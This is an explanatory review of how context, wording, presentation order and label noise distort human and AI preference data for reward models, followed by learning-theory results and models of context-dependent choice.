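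Labels that fitted the assumed rule more closely did not always give a better reward model. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained one group to count points, and that group's choices fitted the points rule much better than those of an untrained group. Yet the reward learned from the trained group's choices led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the points rule, whose labels can leave the underlying reward undetermined.

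These altered questions do not produce a pure framing effect, because "better immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" mean different things. The same person can correctly give opposite answers to them. For example, buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. The neutral question is the ambiguous one, because each person must decide what "prefer" means.

Preference labelling often relies on ambiguous terms of this kind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If each applied their own meaning consistently, they would give the same answers to repeated items, so repeating the items would not reveal the problem.

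### Do reworded prompts get different harm ratings?

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for framing effects in existing AI safety data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 100 people in the United States each rated the same 150 prompts, in a random order, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). A question about the weather served as the example of a 0, and one about child trafficking as the example of a 100.

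No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs with similar meanings. They found seven pairs, and 673 cases in which one person rated both prompts in a pair. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent. In the 281 cases involving those three pairs, the person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person rated a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

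| Subject of the "equivalent" prompts | Average ratings | Over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the first two subjects, the average rating hardly changed. Many people rated the two app prompts very differently, but the differences were about equal in both directions, which noise would also produce. If each rating varied at random with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 16% of pairs would differ by more than 30 points even with identical wording.

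In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues' other dataset, ratings sometimes changed greatly without any rewording. One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But the analysis included only repeated items whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so it can't show how common such changes are.

Only the reactor prompts show a clear average difference, and they are not obviously equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer would recognise both as dangerous, but a layperson could reasonably think maximising a power station's output is a legitimate aim.

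The app prompts are also questionable, because one specifies "without exploiting them" (the weaknesses) while the other asks for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues treated a similar statement of good intentions as a meaningful difference in another pair, about self-injury. By that standard, the app prompts aren't equivalent either. The Goldman Sachs prompts are both harmless, but they ask for different facts. So none of the three pairs tests wording alone.

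In a small follow-up survey, fifteen people rated two reworded pairs, and the average rating differed significantly for one pair. Ghafouri and colleagues report an average shift of 17.7 points across the two pairs, but also that only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed any rating by 15 points or more. These figures are very hard to reconcile, so the survey does not resolve the matter.

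### Are the stricter annotators really more consistent?

The finding that 18.6% of majority harm labels changed when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators does not come from reworded prompts at all. It uses a different measure, which they calculated for each person and each theme, such as privacy or child harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of her ratings chosen at random

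A low ratio means that an annotator gave similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. But such prompts can deserve very different ratings. Li and colleagues built their dataset from sets of prompts, and each set covered one subject with prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. An annotator who notices these differences can get a higher ratio than one who rates everything about a sensitive subject as harmful.

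People with lower ratios tended to give higher harm ratings, with a correlation of −.65 between the ratio and the average rating. The ceiling of the scale could contribute to this, because a strict annotator's ratings bunch together near 100. Dividing by the variance of her other ratings removes some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

Suppose two annotators make no random errors and rank all prompts in the same order. Both give 0 to five harmless prompts outside any harm theme. For five prompts within a theme, the lenient annotator gives 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The strict annotator would give each 60 points more, but the scale stops at 100, so she gives 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. Neither annotator is inconsistent in any ordinary sense, but the ratio of the variance within the theme to the variance across all ten prompts is 0.45 for the lenient annotator and 0.03 for the strict one. Without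 the ceiling, the strict annotator's ratio would be 0.09. The ceiling exaggerates the difference, but most of it comes from the wider gap between her ratings of harmful and harmless prompts.

This example shows only that the correlation could arise without any instability. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report a test that separates these explanations. One such test would be to simulate perfectly steady annotators who differ in strictness and measure how much of the correlation remains.

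The size of the effect on labels is also uncertain. The 13.2-point difference in average ratings is between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. In simulations with panels of five annotators, majority labels changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the panels came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts (18.7%), so the headline figure appears to combine the results of two opposite filters, one keeping only the more consistent annotators and the other only the less consistent.

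Even a small change in strictness would change many labels in this dataset. Li and colleagues deliberately took 64% of the prompts from the three middle levels of an 11-level harm scale, and the simulations counted a prompt as harmful if most ratings were above 50. Removing lenient annotators can therefore change a borderline prompt's label to harmful, even if those annotators were consistent.

A better test of framing would include exact repeats as well as rewordings. If people's ratings differ more between two wordings than between two showings of the same wording, noise cannot explain the extra difference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A separate group could then read both wordings side by side and judge whether they mean the same thing.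 If they see no difference, the extra change in the ratings is a framing effect. Otherwise, the annotators may have answered two different questions.

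## When does averaging remove a context effect, and when does it leave a bias?

Developers usually handle unreliable ratings by collecting several for each item and averaging them. Averaging reduces random error, which pushes labels in no consistent direction, but not systematic error, which keeps pushing them the same way. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that results can be biased even when raters agree closely. A context effect can be either kind of error, depending on which items people rate in which contexts.

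Each rating has four parts:

rating = item value + shift + interaction + noise

The item value is the average rating that the item would get in a neutral context. The shift and the interaction are what the actual context adds. As the number of raters grows, the noise averages out, but the effects of context do not have to:

average rating → item value + average shift + average interaction

Both averages are over the contexts in which people rated that item. Suppose response A is worth 6.0 and response B is worth 5.6, and a favourable context, such as coming straight after a poor response, adds 1 point.

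| Where the favourable context occurs | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| In a random half of all ratings | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| In all of B's ratings and none of A's | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| In a random half of all ratings, but it helps only B | 6.0 | 6.1 |

When contexts are random and the boost applies equally to A and B, both averages are half a point too high, but A still ranks above B. The order reverses if B's share of favourable contexts exceeds A's by more than 40 percentage points, as it does when only B gets the favourable context.

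Adding raters makes this wrong order more likely. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, B has the higher average rating 81% of the time with 10 raters per response and 99.8% of the time with 100.

When the boost applies only to B, random assignment does not remove its effect on the comparison. B's average is 5.6 plus the share of ratings that come from the favourable context, so B overtakes A once that share passes 40%. Whether this is an error depends on what the ratings are for. A is better in neutral contexts and B in favourable ones, so the average ranks them for whatever mix of contexts the raters happened to have. That mix is right if users will see the responses in the same contexts, but it is hard to defend if the context was a poor response that only the rater saw.

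Systematic errors can be less harmful than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) considers labels that record how strongly a person prefers one response over another. It treats raters who are always one level too high or too low as a milder problem than raters who sometimes pick a level at random, because strong preferences still look relatively strong.

### Choices between two responses

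In a direct comparison, context matters when it favours one response, for example the one shown first. Suppose response A's true lead on the Bradley–Terry scale is 0.5, so that people would choose it 62% of the time if order had no effect. If showing A first adds 2 to its lead and showing it second subtracts 2, people choose A 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% when it comes second. When the two orders are equally common, the pooled share is 55%, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry lead of 0.21, so A is still ahead but by less than half of its true lead.

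The lead shrinks because choice shares flatten out near 0% and 100%. Adding 2 to A's lead raises its share by 30 points, while subtracting 2 lowers it by 44. Larger leads hold up better against the same order effect:

| A's true lead | Share without order effect | A shown first | A shown second | Pooled share | Fitted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 92% | 18% | 55% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
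| 2 | 88% | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 98% | 99.8% | 88% | 94% | 2.74 |

Presentation order decides which response wins a majority only when the true lead is below 2, so context matters most between options that are nearly tied, as it did in some of the decoy studies. Pukdee and colleagues similarly prove that a reward model ranks two responses correctly whenever the error in its estimated lead is smaller than the true lead. An error of a given size can therefore cause misranking only in close pairs.

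In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. Consistency was low when they had first called one response only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on stronger preferences. The researchers didn't vary the context between sessions in a controlled way, so these reversals could be ordinary noise.

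An order effect of 2 is probably too large for human labellers who see two responses side by side. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that preference annotators had no overall tendency to choose the first or the second response. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then rated the same pairs later in reverse order, and their ratings were highly consistent. But judging similarity is a different task from choosing a favourite, and an overall test can miss order effects that cancel out, as when some annotators favour the first response and others favour the second.

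Some AI judges favour the first option they see, while others favour the second. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The models saw each pair in both orders. In the 27 runs that recorded position, models chose the first description between 11% and 92% of the time. In the median run, position decided 40% of the items, meaning that the model chose the first description in both orders or the second in both.

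Comparisons between leads would still be valid if every lead shrank by the same proportion, but Żatuchin found large differences in shrinkage. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to favour its own product descriptions over human ones by 19.5 percentage points less than it favoured other models' descriptions. Its choice had depended on position in 72% of the items with its own descriptions but only 26% of the others. Among items where it chose the same text in both orders, the gap disappeared, and its own descriptions were 1.9 points ahead.

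### When ratings and choices give different winners

Average ratings and pooled choices can also rank responses differently. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the training data. They prove that if all pairs are equally likely to be compared, a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their average chance of beating the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds independent variation with the same distribution to every option, under a mild condition on that distribution. Without such an assumption, no method is guaranteed to recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

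The earlier example shows why. Suppose the favourable context helps only B and occurs in 45% of cases, and people always choose whichever response is better for them at that moment. B's average value is 6.05, slightly above A's 6.00, but A wins 55% of the comparisons. B wins by 0.6 points in the favourable context and loses by 0.4 otherwise, but the labels record only which response won, not by how much.

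More data will not fix a model that cannot represent the context effect. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that no set of scores could reproduce. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted choice shares fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. For preferences that scores could reproduce, the error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

### Swapped choices and flipped labels

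In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu studied how firmly people hold their preferences between AI responses and how much damage wrong labels do. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses. After half of these choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked the worker to explain the choice. Four times per worker, the page instead showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

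Workers noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 workers noticed none. In 42 cases, the reason they gave described the response they had originally rejected. In 69 it fitted the one they had chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to match to either.

The 69 reasons that fitted the original choice suggest that some workers remembered what they had liked and didn't check the text in front of them. Others may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because workers made their choices before the swap and nobody asked them to choose again. The experiment is good evidence that people will defend a choice they did not make, but it does not measure how often a new context would change their choice.

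Wu then tested the effect of wrong labels on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 160,800 training comparisons of AI responses. Wu flipped a random share of the labels, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result, and tested them on unaltered labels. The average margin by which a model scored the preferred response above the other fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy was much less sensitive, dropping for the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

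Simple arithmetic predicts most of this. If a share ε of the labels flip at random, a response that people prefer with probability p wins this share of the labels:

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

With p at 80% and ε at 20%, the share is 68%, and the lead falls from 1.39 to 0.75. It stays positive until half of the labels are flipped. Random flips therefore have much the same result as an order effect that favours each response equally often.

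A smaller lead can still matter in practice. Wu used each reward model to select the best of up to 64 candidate responses for each of 200 prompts, then scored the selections with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit over random selection shrank as the share of flipped labels increased and vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen no problem.

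Flipping the labels of close pairs did more damage than flipping those of clear pairs. Wu trained further models after flipping the labels of either the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners or the 30% that were closest. For the smaller model, flipping the clearest pairs changed its preference on 23% of the test pairs, while flipping the closest changed it on 40%. Randomly flipping half of all labels changed it on 44%. Wu argues that much of what a reward model learns comes from close pairs. The size of the difference is still surprising, because a reversed label on a clear pair should also push a model strongly in the wrong direction.

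None of these flips came from a real context effect. The random flips had no cause that a developer could record, and the targeted flips reversed every label on the closest pairs. A context that favoured each response equally often would make those labels close to random, which is less harmful than reversing them all. The training data also contained a lot of disagreement before any labels were flipped. The workers in the first experiment agreed with HH-RLHF's own labels only 56% of the time.

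### Can a richer noise model absorb the effect?

Some researchers think the solution is to model label errors in more detail. Many existing methods assume the same error rate for every pair, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) let the error rate ε vary from pair to pair. They estimate it from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable the responses are to a language model, and the gap between their scores. They prove that if the estimated error rates are correct, training on the flipped labels leads to the same preferences as training on clean ones.

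With 40% of the labels flipped in one dataset, their method chose the preferred response 70.8% of the time, compared with 51.9% for standard training. It also led by 73.1% to 68.2% with no added flips, so some of its advantage has another source, perhaps errors already in the data. The test favoured the method because the researchers generated the flips with the same type of formula that it fits, although they made the test harder by letting the method use only response lengths.

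Siththaranjan and colleagues instead use a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, not a single score. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. A standard model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 4%, but was useless for judging helpfulness.

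The new models could detect that information was missing, and they didn't need labels showing which question each rater had answered. In one version, the response accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in scores when each set was used separately, but only 53% when the sets were combined. Ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate from the range reduced the jailbreak rate to 13% or 20%, depending on the version, and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points.

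Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that effects shared by many raters are a separate problem from noise. Their example is distressing work that leads raters to prefer emotionally validating responses. If 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a response, its overall share rises by 3 points, however many raters there are. A tie becomes 53% to 47%, a lead of 0.12 in log-odds.

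Training a language model to earn high scores can magnify a response's small lead in score. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula, the odds of producing the favoured response grow by a factor of e^(lead/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. With λ at 0.1, a lead of 0.12 makes the odds 3.3 times as high. They have no direct evidence that preference labellers are affected this way, and present the idea as a hypothesis to test.

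Whether a noise model can correct for a context effect depends mainly on whether the context sometimes favors one option and sometimes the other. In the order example, a flip rate of 28% turns A's true share of 62% into the pooled 55%, so a model given this rate could recover the 62%. But a true share of 55% with no flips would produce the same labels, so we would have to estimate the rate from other pairs. No flip rate can reduce 62% below 38%. If A always came second, people would choose it 18% of the time, and a flip model could fit those labels only by getting A's quality wrong.

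### What randomisation fixes

Randomising the order of responses breaks the link between an item and its context. In the first table, it would move the developer from the row where B gets all the favourable contexts to the row where A and B get equal shares. This takes little effort and removes one of the worst errors, but it balances the contexts only on average. If each response gets a single rating, then in a quarter of cases B gets the favourable context and A does not, which puts B ahead even without noise. With five ratings each, the imbalance is large enough to reverse the order about 5% of the time. A developer can avoid this by using each context equally often for each response.

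Randomisation does not remove interactions, even if the order effect is small on average. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), AI judges scored responses using a rubric. The researchers compared the rankings from a fixed order of the rubric's contents with those from balanced orders. Even for the judge with the least position bias, the top-ranked response changed for 21–38% of prompts, depending on the dataset.

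Randomisation also doesn't restore the size of a lead. To recover it, the developer has to record the order and use it in the analysis. When A comes first, its 92% share corresponds to a lead of 2.5, and when it comes second, its 18% share corresponds to −1.5. The average of the two leads is 0.5, the true value, whereas pooling the choices before calculating the lead gives 0.21. Żatuchin also recommends recording position and modelling its effect rather than discarding the items that position decided. The sequence corrections for ratings also require a record of the order.

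*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an AI evaluator that had learned to prefer whichever reply came first. Scoring each pair in both orders made it possible to separate the part of the score that depended on the replies from the part that depended on their order. On average, the order part was 1.5 times as large as the reply part. Shuffling the order of the replies in the test pairs would have balanced this preference across the dataset but left it in every individual score.

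Averaging can mislead a developer who compares groups of responses, such as those from two versions of a model. Li and Ding show that shuffling and averaging accept-or-reject verdicts finds the best single item if it is far enough ahead of the rest. They also simulated two groups of 15 items with equal average quality on the log-odds scale, where quality varied much more in one group than in the other. A standard test on the average acceptance rates gave a false positive in 18% of simulations with 30 shuffled batches and in 55% with 150. With larger numbers of batches, a statistical model with terms for order and batch kept the error rate close to the intended 5%. Averaging percentages can distort group differences even without order effects, so order effects are not the root cause. The test's result is an error only if the developer wants to compare quality on the log-odds scale rather than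 acceptance rates.

Randomising the wording works only if every version asks the same question. The helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF are answers to different questions, and a reward model trained on both did worse at each task than a model trained for that task alone. Even with identical wording, some disagreement will remain because people have different tastes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many disagreements about AI responses to things like length, format and whether a refusal was appropriate. Filtering out the less consistent annotators doesn't reliably isolate context effects either, because in Ghafouri and colleagues' data it also changed the mix of strict and lenient people.

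Randomisation also cannot remove the effect of a context that all raters share, such as the same AI suggestion or a rule that they must pick a single answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate real differences of interpretation from lapses of attention and from the effect of this rule on people who find more than one answer reasonable. In their study of toxicity ratings, the usual way of checking AI judges against human labels selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable answer. They suggest letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, which would also identify many of the close calls where context can most easily change a rater's answer.

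## How much data would a context-dependent judge take to learn?

If a context effect does not average out, a model that imitates human verdicts has to learn it. The number of examples it needs depends on how many forms the effect could take.

Learning theorists study this question in a setting called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Someone draws menus of options at random and records what a judge picks from each. The learner is given the kind of rule the judge follows, such as choosing by a fixed ranking, but not the specific rule. It adopts any rule of that kind that fits all the examples. We can then ask how many examples the learner needs to have at least a 95% chance of adopting a rule that is wrong on at most 10% of further menus.

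Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. A ranking that is wrong on more than 10% of menus has less than a 0.9^m chance of fitting m random examples. The chance that any such ranking fits them all is therefore below 3,628,800 × 0.9^m, which drops under 5% at m = 172. So with 172 random examples, there is a more than 95% chance that every ranking that fits them all is right on at least 90% of menus.

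The other extreme is a judge whose choice from one menu gives no information about her choice from any other. Ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more, and the learner can only memorise her choices from the menus it has seen and guess on the rest. If all menus are equally common, the learner needs about 2,100 choices to get its error down to 10%. With 20 options, learning the ranking takes at most 431 choices, while learning this judge's arbitrary rule takes about 2.3 million.

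The gap is also visible in the length of the description. Specifying one ranking of ten options takes log₂(10!), or about 22 bits. Specifying a separate choice from every menu takes

Σ (number of menus with k options) × log₂(k) ≈ 2,290 bits

### Kalai's theorem

A more general measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) describes it as roughly the size of the largest data set that a theory can always explain. Suppose a judge ranks responses A, B and C. Her answers to "A or B?" and "B or C?" can form any of four combinations. If we also ask "A or C?", some combinations are impossible, because she can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The VC dimension of rankings of three options is therefore 2. For N options it is N − 1, because any N different pairs include a loop of this kind.

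The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the VC dimension. Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, proved that choice by a fixed ranking of N options can be learned from a number of examples proportional to N. He also proved that no kind of rule that treats all options alike can be learned from a number of examples that grows more slowly than N.

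This worst-case guarantee holds for every ranking and every way of drawing the menus, as long as future menus come from the same source as the examples. A reward model trained on pairs with an obvious winner, for instance, has no guarantee on close pairs. The simple version also assumes that the judge never makes random errors. Such errors would raise the number of examples needed to learn any rule.

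The theorem also requires a fixed list of options. Basu and Echenique note that consistent preferences over an unlimited range of options have an infinite VC dimension. If every question compares two options that appear nowhere else, any set of answers fits some ranking, so past answers don't help predict the next one. AI responses are close to this case, since labellers rarely see the same text twice. We therefore can't learn to predict even a perfectly consistent judge of such responses unless her verdicts depend on features that the responses share.

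### A committee that contradicts itself

Some judges that break the rules of rational choice are still fairly easy to learn. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, studied committees that choose between two options by majority vote, with each member following a fixed ranking. A committee of three can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Preference datasets that record the majority label of three annotators can contain the same kind of loop.

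Learning such a committee exactly can require seeing every pair. With 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs, whereas a teacher could convey a single ranking with 999 well-chosen ones. Predicting most of the committee's choices takes far fewer examples. The number needed depends on the VC dimension, which Salant's bounds put between 2,994 and about 29,900 for 1,000 options, compared with 999 for one ranking and 499,500 for arbitrary choices between pairs. The number of examples is still proportional to the number of options. The same result applies to one person who has three criteria and picks whichever option wins on at least two.

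Larger committees can be harder to learn, because with enough members a majority vote can produce any pattern of choices. If every decision has a clear margin, though, the committee's size doesn't affect the difficulty. In *Learnability and Rationality of Choice*, an earlier version of his paper, Kalai (2001) conjectured that the choices of a large society are never learnable when they genuinely aggregate individual choices.

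Dropping a rationality assumption can also greatly increase the amount of data needed. Basu and Echenique compare theories of how people bet on uncertain events. Under expected utility, a person assigns one probability to each possible state of the world, and the VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of states. In one theory designed to explain why people dislike bets with unknown odds, a person considers several sets of probabilities and judges each bet by the set that gives it the lowest expected utility. With three or more states, this theory has an infinite VC dimension, because nothing limits which sets of probabilities a person might consider. Such a limit would lower the VC dimension.

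### How many rankings explain a set of choices?

Another way to measure departures from rationality is to count the rankings needed to explain a person's choices. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) let the person use different rankings for different menus and look for the smallest number that explains every choice. Their first example is a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also lists frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner may have a good reason to switch, since frog's legs can be a sign of a skilled kitchen.

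For N options, N − 1 rankings can explain any set of choices. There is always some option b that the person does not choose from the full menu. Each other option a gets one ranking, with a first and b second. If the person chooses a from some menu, the ranking with a first explains the choice. If they choose b, the menu must lack at least one option x, because they do not choose b from the full menu. The ranking with x first then places b above everything else on the menu.

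Kalai and colleagues also proved that almost all possible patterns of choice need this many rankings when N is large. This result gives every possible pattern equal weight, and nearly all of them look random, so we can infer little about people from it.

The number of rankings needed to explain a rule is also a poor guide to how complicated the rule is. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, to avoid seeming greedy, follows a very short rule. With N slices, explaining it takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up, or 4 for ten slices. Always voting for the median candidate on a left–right scale is also a short rule, but with 10,000 candidates, explaining it takes more than 9,400 rankings. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is crude.

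Applying the earlier calculation to these rules gives a different picture:

| Rule for ten options | Rankings needed | Bits to specify | Random examples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best | 1 | 22 | at most 172 |
| Choose the second-best | 4 | 22 | at most 172 |
| Switch rankings when one particular option is present | 2 | 47 | at most 338 |
| Any choice from any menu | up to 9 | 2,290 | about 2,100 |

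A judge who chooses the second-best option violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, but this rule is no harder to learn than choosing the best. These figures assume that the learner knows the form of the rule. A learner who doesn't know which of the two rules the judge follows needs at most 179 examples. The main difficulty is having a short list of candidate rules that includes the right one.

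### Testing for every possible violation

A fully general check of whether context matters, done before trying to model it, is impractical when there are many options. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that the number of choices such a check needs grows at least exponentially with the number of options. Once there are enough options, each additional one multiplies the minimum number of choices by about 1.4.

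Their worst case pairs the best possible test with the violation that is hardest for it to detect, among all violations of at least a given size. The proof starts with a judge who picks every option on every menu equally often. It then raises some of these probabilities slightly and lowers others, so that the changes cancel out within each menu and, for each option, across menus. The totals for each menu and each option therefore stay the same, and the changes can be arranged in so many ways that a test cannot be designed in advance to target the right arrangement.

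The bound is much smaller if the test has to cover only some menus. For pairs alone, it grows in proportion to the number of options. Experiments on the attraction effect need even less data, because the researchers know in advance which option should gain. Huber and colleagues needed only 153 students. The exponential bound therefore reflects the number of conceivable violations, and a particular person's violation may be very simple.

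Restricting the alternative model helps in practice too. Seshadri and colleagues simulated a judge whose choices among six options obeyed independence. Testing independence against a model with only pairwise influences, which adds 24 parameters, wrongly rejected it no more than about 5% of the time, as intended. Testing it against a model that allows any pattern of choices, which adds 124 parameters, wrongly rejected it far too often unless the sample was large.

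### Letting options influence one another in pairs

That pairwise model comes from splitting an option's appeal into layers. In a menu C, the score of option x is

score(x in C) = v(x) + Σ v(x | z) + Σ v(x | z, w) + …

The first term is the appeal of x on its own. The second adds the separate influence of every other option z, the third adds the joint influence of every pair z and w, and so on. The chance of choosing x is then

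P(x from C) = e^score(x in C) / Σ e^score(y in C)

where the sum covers every option y in the menu. With all its layers, the formula can describe any pattern of choice probabilities, and the number of parameters grows exponentially. Stopping after the first term leaves one score per option. Seshadri and colleagues stop after the second, which gives n(n − 1) − 1 parameters for n options. They call this the context-dependent random utility model.

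Two layers are enough to produce an attraction effect. Suppose A and B both score 0 and do not influence each other. We then add a decoy that scores −3 and raises A's score by 0.5. A's share rises from 50% to 61%, while B gets 37% and the decoy 2%.

The data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, provided the menus are varied enough. Seshadri and colleagues prove that menus of a single size are never enough to determine the influences. A preference dataset containing only pairs, however large, therefore cannot show how a third response would change the choice.

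When there are many options, even n² parameters can be too many to learn. The researchers also tried a compressed model, which gives each option two short lists of numbers, one for how other options affect it and one for how it affects them. They tested it on 3,355 answers to a puzzle in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the odd one out. With 120 photographs, the full pairwise model has 14,279 parameters, while a compressed model with two numbers per list has 480. Compressed models predicted new answers better than the full pairwise model, and much better than a model with one score per photograph.

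Correct answers to this puzzle must violate independence, because a beach is the odd one out among mountains but not among other beaches. People who answer correctly follow a simple rule about similarity.

### Letting features do the work

A parameter for each pair of options is useless for an essay or AI response that nobody has judged before. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, attach the influences to features instead. Their main model scores an option by

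score(x in C) = (θ + A · average features of C) · features of x

Here θ holds the usual weight of each feature, and the matrix A determines how the average features of the available options change those weights. In the paper's example, a diner normally gives service speed and wine selection a weight of 1 each. If all the restaurants on offer are cheap, the weight on speed rises to 2 and the weight on wine falls to 0. If all are expensive, the reverse happens. For d features, the model has d² + d parameters, regardless of how many restaurants exist.

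They compared it with the same model without A on several public datasets. The second column below shows how much A reduced log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the option the person chose. The last two columns show the chosen option's position in the model's ranking on new data, from 0 for first to 1 for last.

| Choices between | Reduction in log loss | Position without A | Position with A |
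|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative-fuel cars | 0.142 | 0.294 | 0.266 |
| Shapes of voting districts | 0.028 | 0.401 | 0.376 |
| Types of sushi | 0.010 | 0.273 | 0.274 |
| Hotels in search results | 0.007 | 0.386 | 0.380 |

All four reductions in log loss were statistically significant, but predictions of new choices improved significantly only for the cars and the hotels. The hotel dataset has over 270,000 choices, enough to detect even a tiny improvement. The context terms made no significant difference on two other sets of car choices, but they improved the fit in all 13 datasets on how people form links in online and social networks.

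Tomlinson and Benson caution that their results are correlations. They found that people pick more expensive hotels when the hotels in the search results have high star ratings. Seeing good hotels might make people willing to spend more, but people who plan to spend more may also search in ways that bring up better hotels.

### Capping the order of interaction

The remaining layers of the formula describe joint influences. The compromise effect may need one, because an option is in the middle only when both extremes are present. *DeepHalo*, a neural network by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), lets a researcher decide how many other options can act jointly. It repeats one step:

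new description of x = previous description of x + (summary of the menu × function of x's own features)

The summary is an average over the current descriptions of all the options. After one step, each other option can influence x separately. After two, pairs of other options can influence x jointly, because the descriptions being averaged already reflect the rest of the menu. In the basic version, the number of steps therefore limits how many other options can jointly influence x.

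Zhang and colleagues tested the network on bookings at one hotel and on two surveys of how people travel around San Francisco. The models' inputs included which options were available but not the features of those options. The table gives log loss on new choices.

| Choices | One score per option | Pairwise influences | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to work | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.807 |
| Travel to shops | 1.726 | 1.569 | 1.526 |
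| Hotel rooms | 0.774 | 0.756 | 0.748 |

For travel to work, the first two figures correspond to typical probabilities of 39% and 44% for the option the person took. Pairwise influences alone achieved 93% of DeepHalo's improvement for travel to work, 79% for travel to shops and 70% for hotel rooms. On the shopping trips, Zhang and colleagues also compared a version in which at most two other options could act jointly with a version that had no cap. The log losses were 1.5339 and 1.5331, so the cap barely worsened the fit. Both losses were measured on the training data, and 3,157 trips may be too few to reveal rare higher-order influences.

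The travel surveys probably overstate the effect of context. The means of transport available to someone depend on where they live and whether they have a car, so the set of options also carries information about the traveller. A model without features can use that information only by treating it as if one option influenced another.

Comparisons on two larger datasets with features are fairer, because they include neural networks that can combine features flexibly but ignore the other options. For 81,086 trips in London, the best of these networks achieved 82% of DeepHalo's improvement over a simple weighted sum of features. For about 276,000 hotel searches, the best achieved about half. Context still improved the predictions, but comparing DeepHalo only with the weighted sum would exaggerate how much.

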